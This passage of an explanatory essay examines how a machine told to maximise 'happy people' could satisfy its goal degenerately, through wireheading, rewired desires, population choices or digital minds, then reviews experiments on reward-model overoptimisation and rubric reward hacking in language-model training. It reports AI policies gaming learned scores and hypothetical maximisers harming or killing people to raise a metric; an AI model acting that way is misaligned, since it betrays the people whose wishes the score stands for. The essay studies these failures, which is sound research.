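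A more scientific definition of pleasure doesn't help. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, a sensation isn't pleasant in itself but becomes so when "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add what neuroscientists call a pleasure gloss. A maximiser of human pleasure in this sense could apply the strongest possible gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains to apply it all to one easily arranged experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. If "pleasure" means any reward signal, including one in a computer, the maximiser could run trillions of tiny programs with their signals turned up. Each definition covers part of how pleasure is produced but leaves out the activities that normally cause it.

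People in a bliss loop have no friends, plans or knowledge of the world, and no variety. But unlike the people with frozen smiles, they really do feel good. (It is much less clear that the tiny programs feel anything.)

### Satisfaction with life

Hibbard also moved away from his original proposal. In 2004 he suggested that people's expressions of agreement should correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

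A year later, Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, proposed that machines should value long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure, because people who strive for immediate pleasure tend not to find happiness. The machines would learn what causes lasting satisfaction and give heavy weight to the distant future. Hibbard also dismissed the claim that such machines would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. He argued that the machines would recognise humans and their expressions better than people can, and would keep relearning how to do so.

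Satisfaction is a sensible measure because people know a lot about their own circumstances and can weigh them against their aims. Maximising it would also rule out a drug that people enjoyed for a month and regretted for years, but not one that made them permanently content. People judge their lives against some standard, and lowering the standard may be easier than improving the life. A long time horizon could even favour lowering it, since a permanent change to the brain lasts longer than good luck in work or love. People changed in this way might live in a bare room and still calmly and sincerely call their lives good.

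### Satisfied desires

On another view, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. People usually want things that are good for them, and they know their own wishes better than an official does, so governments and markets often serve people well by giving them what they ask for.

A maximiser can also change what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that it would probably score higher by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for people as they are. People's present preferences are incoherent, so no possible world could satisfy them all, and one person's desires often conflict with another's. If everyone wanted only to lie on the ground, all of them could be satisfied at once. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes a similar outcome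 for the goal of maximising human happiness, in which the AI rewires people to be happiest "sitting quietly in jars".

Muehlhauser and Helm specify that they mean *objective* satisfaction, which requires that the thing someone desires happens. *Subjective* satisfaction is even easier to achieve, because the person only has to believe it has happened. A system could convince a grieving parent that their child was still alive, without changing the parent's desires.

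The people aren't deceived, and they have everything they now want. But they no longer want what they used to want, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of a drug that makes people care only about the drug.

### A flourishing life

The remaining approach, which philosophers call an *objective-list theory*, starts from a list of things that make a life good, whatever the person feels about them. A typical list includes health, knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life. One advantage is that the frozen smile, the bliss loop and the jar all score badly on such a list.

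A list of goods still leaves the programmer with the task Bostrom described, once for each item. If friendship means regular contact with people who describe each other as friends, a system could schedule the contact and train people to use the word. If achievement means completing difficult tasks, it could give everybody an endless supply of hard puzzles with no purpose. If the list leaves out control over one's own life, the system could force all the other goods on people. This outcome would be far better than a bliss loop, but people might live under strict rules and never be able to leave.

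### Where the measures part company

In everyday cases, these readings mostly agree, so people can use the word "happy" for years without finding out which of them they mean. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018) illustrates this with children who hear their parents call a millionaire with a loving family happy and a prisoner in chronic pain sad. From such examples, one child may learn a concept based mainly on positive emotion and another a concept based mainly on quality of life. The two children would give the same answer to nearly every question and might never notice the difference.

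Alexander thinks the difference between measures of happiness appears among the highest-scoring countries. He noted that Scandinavian countries came first on the ladder question, Latin American countries on positive emotion and African countries on meaning in life, while Australia had low rates of depression. His main example contrasted Finland, which had high life evaluations but little positive emotion, with Costa Rica, which had the reverse.

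Current data support the general pattern but not that contrast. Helliwell and colleagues report that six of the top ten countries for positive emotion are Latin American and only one is in Western Europe, whereas eight of the top ten on the ladder are Western industrial countries. But Costa Rica is now fourth on the ladder, with 7.44 against Finland's 7.76. It was 23rd in 2023, according to BBC Travel's *The world's happiest countries for 2026* (2026). Denmark, third on the ladder, also has the highest share of people who report enjoyment, at 93 per cent.

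Senegal is now a better example of how measures of happiness can disagree. Gallup found that 91 per cent of people there had smiled or laughed a lot the day before, the second-highest share in the world, and Senegal ranked first for learning or doing something interesting. Yet 61 per cent had been in physical pain for much of the day, and the country ranks 107th on the life-evaluation ladder. Laos ranks third for smiling but second from bottom for being treated with respect. The exact order at the top means little because each figure has a margin of error of at least two percentage points.

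The ladder score and positive emotion also have partly different causes, as far as national averages can show. Helliwell and colleagues find that social support and freedom predict both, while income and healthy life expectancy predict only the ladder score. A government trying to raise either measure would therefore have reason to protect social support and freedom, but one trying to raise only positive emotion might neglect health.

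*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that some of these components don't rise together even at ordinary levels. It claims that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, so every gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion. A perfect trade-off seems far too strong a claim, since illness or isolation can take away both at once. But if meaning and positive emotion often conflict, people already have to choose between them without any extreme optimisation.

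Another limitation of the country data is that the gaps between definitions are fairly mild. Someone who moved from Denmark to Costa Rica because of a different definition of happiness would lose little by most other definitions. Alexander recognised that this was a poor match for the extreme cases. A person with the strongest arms usually has a good grip too, but a religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable, not second best. He compared the definitions instead to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the region. Surveys of existing countries cover only the shared part of the route, where the definitions still roughly agree.

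### The experience machine

Some people defend a world of bliss, though nobody has much reason to defend one of frozen smiles. The best-known argument against a world of bliss is older than the AI examples. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, thinking you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know they were unreal.

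Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug into his experience machine for life. He concluded that, besides having experiences, they want to do certain things, be a certain kind of person and be in contact with reality. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly argue that our dislike of worlds with maximal pleasure suggests that we value more than pleasure.

Survey experiments have weakened this inference. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told participants that they were already in such a machine. Most chose to stay connected when told that their real life was in a prison, and only about half wanted to leave when told that they were really rich artists. If people refused Nozick's offer purely because they valued reality, far more should have wanted to leave. Part of the refusal seems to come from attachment to the life they already have. Dan Weijers (2014) found that a large majority rejected the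 original machine, but participants were much more evenly divided when choosing for a stranger who had spent time both inside and outside one. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found people more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to enter the machine.

These results show that the wording of the story matters a lot. They don't show that hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good, is true, because many participants still chose reality even though it meant less pleasure. Danaher gives a related warning in another piece for IEET, on the Golem Genie. He notes that the intuitive appeal of a thought experiment can lead to sloppy reasoning, so he sets out the argument as explicit premises before judging it.

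Nozick's machine is also much better than a bliss loop, because it offers a varied life of the user's own choosing and nobody has to enter. Someone willing to plug in might still refuse to repeat one perfect moment for ever. For a strict hedonist, though, variety matters only if people enjoy it. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce looks forward to a biology without suffering and to "gradients of lifelong bliss". People would still feel better at some times than at others, but a simple maximiser of pleasure would have no reason to preserve that difference.

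### A wrong measure or a different goal

Whether a high-scoring outcome counts as degenerate depends on what someone wanted the score to measure, and that differs a lot between the examples.

| Outcome | Who could call it a success | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faces fixed in a smile | Nobody with a serious theory of welfare | Wrong proxy |
| Coached or frightened survey answers | Nobody with a serious theory of welfare | Wrong proxy |
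| Contentment through lower standards | Those who think satisfaction is enough, however it comes about | Disputed |
| Permanent bliss | Hedonists | Disputed |
| Desires rewritten to be easy to satisfy | Those who give new desires the same weight as the old ones | Disputed |
| Good things forced on everyone | Those whose list leaves out control over one's own life | Disputed |

When the proxy is wrong, the people who set the goal would see the outcome and agree that it wasn't what they meant. More evidence could have helped them, because they could have studied when smiles fail to indicate happiness. But evidence about brains wouldn't settle the dispute between Nozick and a hedonist over the bliss loop, because they can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is good. Nozick would see it as a case of extremal Goodhart, while the hedonist would think the system had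 achieved its goal.

Muehlhauser and Helm's argument therefore won't persuade a hedonist who doesn't share their reaction to the bliss-filled world. They present such cases as "intuition pumps", then use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to support their view that human values are complex. But that evidence is about what people value, and a hedonist could accept all of it and reply that people are wrong about what is good for them.

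Most people who ask for "happy people" have never chosen between these theories, and they may have no hidden answer for a system to discover. Alexander says that his own moral sense draws on all the theories at once, so where they diverge, the outcome each one favours repels him because it is so far from what the others favour. He suspects that this problem may have no solution, at least for those who, like him, think that morality depends on what people mean by it. If he is right, then for some extreme outcomes there is no true goal to compare the proxy with. A maximiser would still use its formula to choose one of those outcomes, even though the people living with the result had never settled what they meant by "happy".

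## What would it do with the word "people", and with the adding up?

Suppose the people setting the goal had agreed on one theory of happiness and could give every possible life an exact number for it. The instruction to make as many happy people as possible would still leave open what counts as a person and whether a world is better for having more people in it. Somebody would also have to choose how to combine everyone's happiness into one score, such as the total, the average, or the number or share of people above some threshold. The choice matters most when a system can also decide how many people there will be, and of what kind.

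### Sharing out 1,000 units

In an invented world with 1,000 units of resources, a person with *r* units has a happiness of ln *r*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each doubling of someone's resources adds the same 0.69. A person with one unit has a happiness of 0, which means a life neither worth living nor worth ending, and anyone with less has negative happiness. The world begins with 200 people who each have 5 units and a happiness of 1.61, for a total of 322.

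As long as the same 200 people remain, a maximiser of total happiness cannot raise the total, because they already have equal shares and a unit adds more happiness for a poor person than for a rich one. But it can raise the total by adding people. If *n* people share equally, the total is *n* × ln(1000/*n*), which is greatest at about 368 people. Each then has 2.7 units and a happiness of 1, so the total is 368, but the original 200 have lost more than a third of their happiness. If the world had begun with 500 people at 2 units each, the maximiser would have removed 132 of them, since this raises the total from 347 to 368.

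The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that population should increase until total happiness, not average happiness, is at its greatest. Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, shows that if only the total matters, some much larger population would be better than ten billion people with a very high quality of life, even though its members have lives barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". Parfit calls this the *repugnant conclusion*.

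In the example, 40,000 people with a happiness of 0.01 would have a total of 400, which is more than 368. But the maximiser can't create them, because they would need about 40,400 units. With 1,000 units it could support only 990 people at that level, for a total of about 10. Parfit says that limited resources would also prevent anyone from producing the greatest total this way in the real world. He considers this a merely technical obstacle, so the case can still be used to test the principle.

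The obstacle also depends on the assumed curve, and nobody knows the true curve far outside ordinary lives. With a logarithm, each life needs more than one unit to be worth living, so overcrowding eventually lowers the total. If happiness were √*r* instead, the total would be √(1000*n*) and would rise for as long as the system added people. A population of 100,000 would have a happiness of 0.1 each and a total of 10,000, and the maximiser would keep adding people, moving towards Parfit's enormous, drab population.

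### The average

The average is highest when one person has all 1,000 units, which gives that person a happiness of 6.9. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the average view implies that for any population of people with very good lives, a population of just one slightly happier person would be better.

A maximiser of the average can also raise its score without making anyone happier. Suppose that 100 of the original people have 2 units each and the other 100 have 8, so their happiness is 0.69 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. If the poorer 100 disappear, the average rises to 2.08, even if their resources go to waste. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which the level of the worst-off group is higher because the group that would have been worst off never existed, and says that raising the level this way "has no moral merit". Muehlhauser and Helm give a similar example about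 suffering, in which a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly.

A defender of the average can answer that it should cover the whole lives of everyone who ever lives. Killing a person who had good years ahead then lowers the average, because that person still counts and has had a worse life. This is a good reply to the objection about killing, but the revised average still favours preventing the birth of anyone likely to be less happy than average. It also makes the decision to have a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, an objection that Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, takes from Parfit.

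Huemer adds that, on the average view, creating unhappy people can be better than creating a larger number of happy ones. Suppose we start with the 200 people at 1.61 and ignore resources. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 1.60, while adding 200 people at +1 lowers it to 1.30.

### A line between happy and unhappy

"As many happy people as possible" sounds most like an instruction to count the people who are happy, which requires a threshold for counting as happy. If the threshold is a happiness of 2, each person takes 7.4 units to reach it, so the highest possible count is 135 people, all exactly at the threshold. Giving any of them more would not raise the count. The other 65 of the original 200 don't affect the score whether they live or starve, so the maximiser gives them nothing.

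If the system maximises the share of people above the line, those 65 lower the score, and the system can reach 100 per cent by removing them. The score would be the same with any number of people left from one to 135, so keeping more of them gains the system nothing.

Some philosophers instead hold a *critical-level* view, on which each life adds the amount by which its happiness exceeds the line, or critical level. On some versions, a life below the line subtracts. With the line at 2, the best population is about 50 people at a happiness of 3. Parfit (2016) points out that the repugnant conclusion returns in a weaker form, since a large enough population just above the critical level would still be better than many people with excellent lives. He thinks this would be much less repugnant if lives at that level were reasonably good.

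The subtracting version gives anyone below the line a negative score. The original 200 are glad to be alive, but their scores total −78, so a world without them would score higher. Huemer objects that, on this version, enough lives barely worth living would count as worse than a whole world of tormented people.

### Who counts as a person?

Suppose the system can build a kind of mind that needs a thousand times fewer resources than a human to be equally happy. If these minds count as people, every reading leads to, or at least permits, a population without humans.

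| What the system maximises | Best result with humans only | Best result with the cheaper mind |
|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | 368 people at 1 | About 368,000 minds at 1 |
| Average happiness | 1 person at 6.9 | 1 mind at 13.8 |
| Number at 2 or above | 135 people at 2 | About 135,000 minds at 2 |
| Share at 2 or above | Any number up to 135, all at 2 or above | Any number up to about 135,000, all at 2 or above |

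If "person" means a living human being, minds that need fewer resources would count for nothing, however much they could enjoy or suffer. Defining it by an ability, such as self-awareness, would include them, but a maximiser of total welfare would then look for whatever passes the test with the fewest resources. An essay on the ethics website Reducing Suffering criticises all such cut-offs because two nearly identical creatures on either side of the line would differ completely in moral importance, while two very different ones above it would count the same. The essay proposes a continuous scale of moral standing instead.

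A continuous scale may not protect humans either. If each cheap mind counts for a hundredth of a person, 368,000 of them have a weighted total of 3,680, ten times what humans could achieve. If each counts for a ten-thousandth, their total is about 37, and the system would still choose humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give the general rule in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones do. They think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare for their cost.

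Digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources in several ways besides size. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold difference. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than human brains and fit many years of experience into one. Their pleasures might not fade with boredom and tolerance the way human pleasures do. Engineered minds also needn't feel pain more intensely than pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that humans do because a few moments in a fire can end all chance of having children, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much.

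The conclusion holds even if happiness isn't pleasure. If welfare means getting what one wants, a designer could create minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. If it means having certain objective goods, digital minds might form more and deeper friendships than people can. Some theories exclude silly desires like the one about stars, but Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could just as easily desire love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those desires with few resources in a virtual world. All this assumes that digital minds can have welfare, which on most theories of happiness requires consciousness.

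### The utility monster

Nozick, who devised the experience machine, also imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from any resources than other people lose by giving them up. He thought this was embarrassing for utilitarians because their theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster.

Suppose the monster joins the 200 people in the example, and its happiness equals the number of units it has, without diminishing returns. If the system maximises total happiness but may not remove anybody, it takes units from each person until they have one left and a happiness of 0. The monster gets 800 units, and total happiness rises from 322 to 800. If the system may remove people, the monster gets their last units too.

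Parfit doesn't think this is a good objection to the total view. The monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours, and he argues that a case nobody can imagine can't test a moral principle. But he calls the huge population in the repugnant conclusion another utility monster, one we can imagine because it consists of many lives of a kind we understand. Shulman and Bostrom reply in effect that the original monster may become a practical question, because there are so many possible ways to create minds that use resources exceptionally well. They call such minds *super-beneficiaries*, partly because "monster" could be insulting to a being with an extraordinarily good life.

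*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the paper doesn't distinguish one being whose claims outweigh ours from many beings whose claims together outweigh ours. This is fair for some of the ways the paper says digital minds could outweigh us. A mind that is merely quick to copy has no stronger claim than a human, and someone who would never give priority to Nozick's utility monster might still save a thousand ordinary lives before one. However, the two cases end equally badly for the 200 people in the example.

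Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They instead favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

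The compromise works only if the world is very wealthy. With 1,000 units in total, the 200 people would share a tenth of a unit. The world would need 10 million units for them to keep the 5 units each that they have now. Even then, a maximiser of the total would reject the compromise, because giving humans nothing would make the total very slightly higher.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers don't regard a world like Parfit's as a failure. Tännsjö (2002) defends it in *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion*. According to Huemer, Tännsjö also thinks that even privileged people in rich societies typically have lives only barely worth living, in which case Parfit's enormous population would live much as those people do. Shulman and Bostrom write that, for anyone who thinks it important to create good new lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would itself be a catastrophe.

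Huemer's main argument compares three worlds:

- World A has one million people at a welfare level of 100.
- World A+ has the same million at 101, plus 99 million people at 1.
- World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

A+ seems better than A, because the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more welfare in total and on average and shares it equally. So if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, Z is better than A. Anyone who disagrees must reject one of these steps. Parfit tries to avoid the conclusion by suggesting that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, can make a change bad however much welfare people gain. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, someone else only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to the singer Enya, so it is hard to see which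 step down could be too large for any gain in welfare to make up for.

He also explains why people might wrongly prefer A. They may imagine which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They also find large numbers hard to grasp, and underestimate how small amounts add up. Few people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick.

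These are serious reasons to distrust a gut reaction to huge populations. But Huemer compares the worlds only by welfare and sets aside freedom, justice and knowledge. Someone can agree with him about Z and still object to a machine that takes resources from a million flourishing people to create it. A system whose only goal is total happiness would weigh nothing else against the gain.

The Reducing Suffering essay offers a different defence, arguing that a machine that satisfies preferences won't produce an outcome nobody wants. This reassures humans only while they make up most of the beings whose preferences count. The essay allows the preferences of others to override human ones, and 368,000 new minds might not object to a world without humans.

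### Making people happy or making happy people

Most of the trouble so far comes from treating a new happy person as a gain. The philosopher Jan Narveson denied that it is one: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Broome 2005). Broome calls this the *intuition of neutrality* and considers it our most common intuition on the subject.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argues that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" never meant the greatest number of people. He imagines the king of Fervia announcing that the general happiness of the Fervians will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks the same is true of the birth of a happy child. If it doesn't affect anyone else, it has made nobody happier, since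 the child wasn't less happy before. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million who were just as happy. Narveson answered that this was a matter of taste, not morality.

A system that maximises the total happiness of the 200 people alive at the start does best by leaving them all with their 5 units. Extra people and digital minds would use resources without adding to the score. Killing anyone would lower the score, provided that the dead stay on the list and the happiness they would have had is lost from the total. This small change in wording therefore rules out the crowd, the 368,000 minds and the single rich survivor.

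The list has to name particular people, though. Narveson puts the utilitarian rule as "if a person exists, he should be as happy a[s] possible", and a system that took this literally could satisfy it by making sure that no person exists. He notes that a rule of this form can't be broken when there is nobody for it to apply to, so childless couples do no wrong by it, but he obviously didn't mean the rule to permit killing.

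A fixed list also leaves out everyone born later. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict version gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Huemer imagines people now alive gaining slightly from the creation of ten billion others who live in constant agony. If only existing people count, this is an improvement. Narveson did hold that it is wrong to have a child who would be miserable. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends this asymmetry, arguing that there is a strong reason against creating lives not worth living but no reason to create good ones for their own sake. A designer would have to add a separate rule against creating miserable lives.

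One could count new people but give existing ones extra weight, which Shulman and Bostrom think has wider appeal. The weight would have to be enormous to protect existing people from losing resources to minds that need very little. One unit can create 368 such minds, each with a happiness of 1. If the happiness of the 200 existing people counts ten times as much as anyone else's, and the system can't remove them, it still takes units from them until each has 0.027 left and a happiness of −3.6. Their happiness would have to count 368 times as much for them to keep one unit each.

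Narveson's distinction also doesn't help once the new minds exist, whoever made them, because they are then people one can make happier. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a related puzzle about an agent that is still deciding whether to create someone. If that person's interests count only once the agent has decided to create her, they can start or stop counting each time the agent changes its mind.

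The distinction also doesn't stop a system from favouring some existing people over others. If the goal is only to maximise the number of people who reach a happiness of 2, the system can still raise 135 of the 200 to that level and let the others starve. A utility monster could also be someone who already exists. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an existing digital mind could gain from running faster, and that at low speeds the benefit would grow almost in proportion to the money spent. If one of the 200 were such a mind, a system maximising their total happiness could give it 801 units and leave the other 199 with one each, without creating anybody.

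## Has pushing a learned score too far been observed in experiments?

Nobody has built a machine that maximises human happiness, so the outcomes described so far are thought experiments. But AI developers routinely train systems to score highly on a learned measure of what people like. They can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which one people will prefer. The reward model can then score any answer, and developers adjust a second model, called the *policy*, so that its answers score higher.

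The reward model's score is a proxy for how people would judge an answer, so people may not like the policy's answers once training has pushed that score very high. Checking this directly is expensive, because people would have to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training.

### A model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model's score is defined as the true goal. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy is trained only on the smaller model's scores. The researchers track both scores as they optimise the policy harder against the smaller model.

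Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the experimenters held back a tenth of them for testing. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters.

The experimenters raised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers to a question and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, they train the policy to be more likely to write high-scoring answers. They used KL divergence, a statistic that developers often limit as a precaution, to measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original policy. For best-of-n, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000, so generating sixty times as many answers less than doubles the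 KL divergence.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average change in gold score:

Best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. For best-of-n, the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

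The decline can be gradual. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at the best of about 150 answers. The best of 60,000 has lost about a third of the gain, and losing all of it would take the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well.

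Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the usual one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

These are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much messier. One is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a remark about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out any mismatch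 between the labels and what people really want.

### How much of the decline is extremal?

Gao and colleagues sort their results into Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart effect. Regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start. But if gold scores and errors followed independent bell curves, this effect alone would never make the gold score fall. The gold score does fall, so either the errors have a different distribution or another type of Goodhart is involved.

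They expect that the fall is mainly extremal and associate it with β. When optimised hard, the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. This is the same mistake as extending a straight line from 10 hours of company a week to 112. This explanation also fits the finding that larger reward models have a smaller β, since larger models may learn rules that hold over a wider range.

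The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The thick-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied could also make the gold score fall from a peak. If those errors are unrelated to quality, though, the score would fall no lower than the average for a random answer. A gold score that fell below its starting level would therefore be stronger evidence of an extremal failure than one that only fell from its peak. The fitted formulas predict a fall below the starting level, and even a loss without limit, but only at distances where they may no longer hold.

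### Small worlds with the wrong reward

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in artificial worlds small enough to analyse completely. These included square grids with goals in the corners, a grid with a cliff, branching trees, and worlds where each action leads to random places. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies for it, some close to the true reward and others increasingly different, up to one unrelated to it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

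In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. This figure is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail, because it depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards and includes even tiny drops. But the experiments show that the failure can happen without language, human judges or a flawed reward model.

The explanation is geometric. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction through it. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the initial movement raises both, but sliding along the face may not raise the true reward.

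An invented example in two dimensions shows why. The proxy is *x*, the true reward is 0.5*x* + 0.87*y*, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. No policy can have *x* + *y* above 10. Starting from (0, 0), the optimiser moves to (10, 0), and the true reward rises from 0 to 5. From there, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*. When it reaches (15, −5), the proxy has risen to 15 but the true reward has fallen to about 3.2. The planner in the earlier budget example followed a similar path.

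If the true reward is instead 0.87*x* + 0.5*y*, only 30 degrees from the proxy, it rises throughout, from 8.7 at the boundary to about 10.5 at the end. A better proxy can therefore be safe to maximise here, whereas in Garrabrant's circle even a correlation of 0.99 didn't prevent the failure. The results differ because these worlds have flat faces and corners, and two similar directions often lead to the same corner.

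Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. The optimiser should stop when a step raises the proxy by less than sin θ times what an equally long step straight in the proxy's direction would. In the example, each step along the boundary raises *x* by 0.71 times as much as an equally long step straight to the right. If θ is 60 degrees, sin θ is 0.87, so the optimiser stops at the peak, (10, 0). If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so it continues.

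The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle would begin to fall, even though others might not. A true reward of 0.5*x* − 0.87*y*, for example, is also 60 degrees from the proxy but would have kept rising along the boundary.

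The designer must also know θ, and the rule can fail completely if the real angle is larger than the one used. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. For "happy people", the experts would first have to agree on what "happy" means.

### Images that nobody recognises

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune (2015) searched for images that leading image classifiers of the time would assign to a class with near certainty. Many of the results were unrecognisable to people. One looked like television static, but the classifier was almost certain that it was a lion. A high lion score does go with lions among photographs, but the search produced images very unlike photographs, so this is a clear case of extremal Goodhart.

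A classifier can also learn the wrong cue from ordinary photographs. Maier and colleagues mention one that recognised insects well, partly by the leaves behind them, and could fail when the background changed. Maximising its insect score might produce a picture of leaves with no insect.

The result is different for classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate alterations to an image. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that raising a class score in such a model produces recognisable pictures of the class. However, they started from a rough image based on the class and limited how far the search could move from it, so they came nowhere near searching all possible images for the highest score. Yudkowsky's argument about molecular smiley faces depended on how a machine generalises from its examples, and these experiments show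 that training can change that a great deal.

### Marking by checklist

Many developers now use a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for a good answer, instead of a reward model for open-ended questions. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with a cheap judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

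The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent. By step 600, the weaker judge's score had reached 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's had fallen to about 28. The decline was much larger on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46.

Some criteria, such as being well organised, appear in many rubrics. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn credit under each of these rubrics, whatever the rest of the answer contains. This is causal Goodhart, since good answers often have a tidy summary but adding one doesn't make an answer good. This alone would explain why the stronger judge's score stopped rising, but not why it fell. Yang and colleagues found that answers became more alike and more formulaic late in training. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's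 errors might have changed along with the answers, although a constant bias couldn't have made its score fall.

To counter this, they leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. In the best case, this reduced the decline in science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge and a strong one in otherwise identical training runs. They measured the share of newly credited criteria for which a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected the credit. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. The most common error was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

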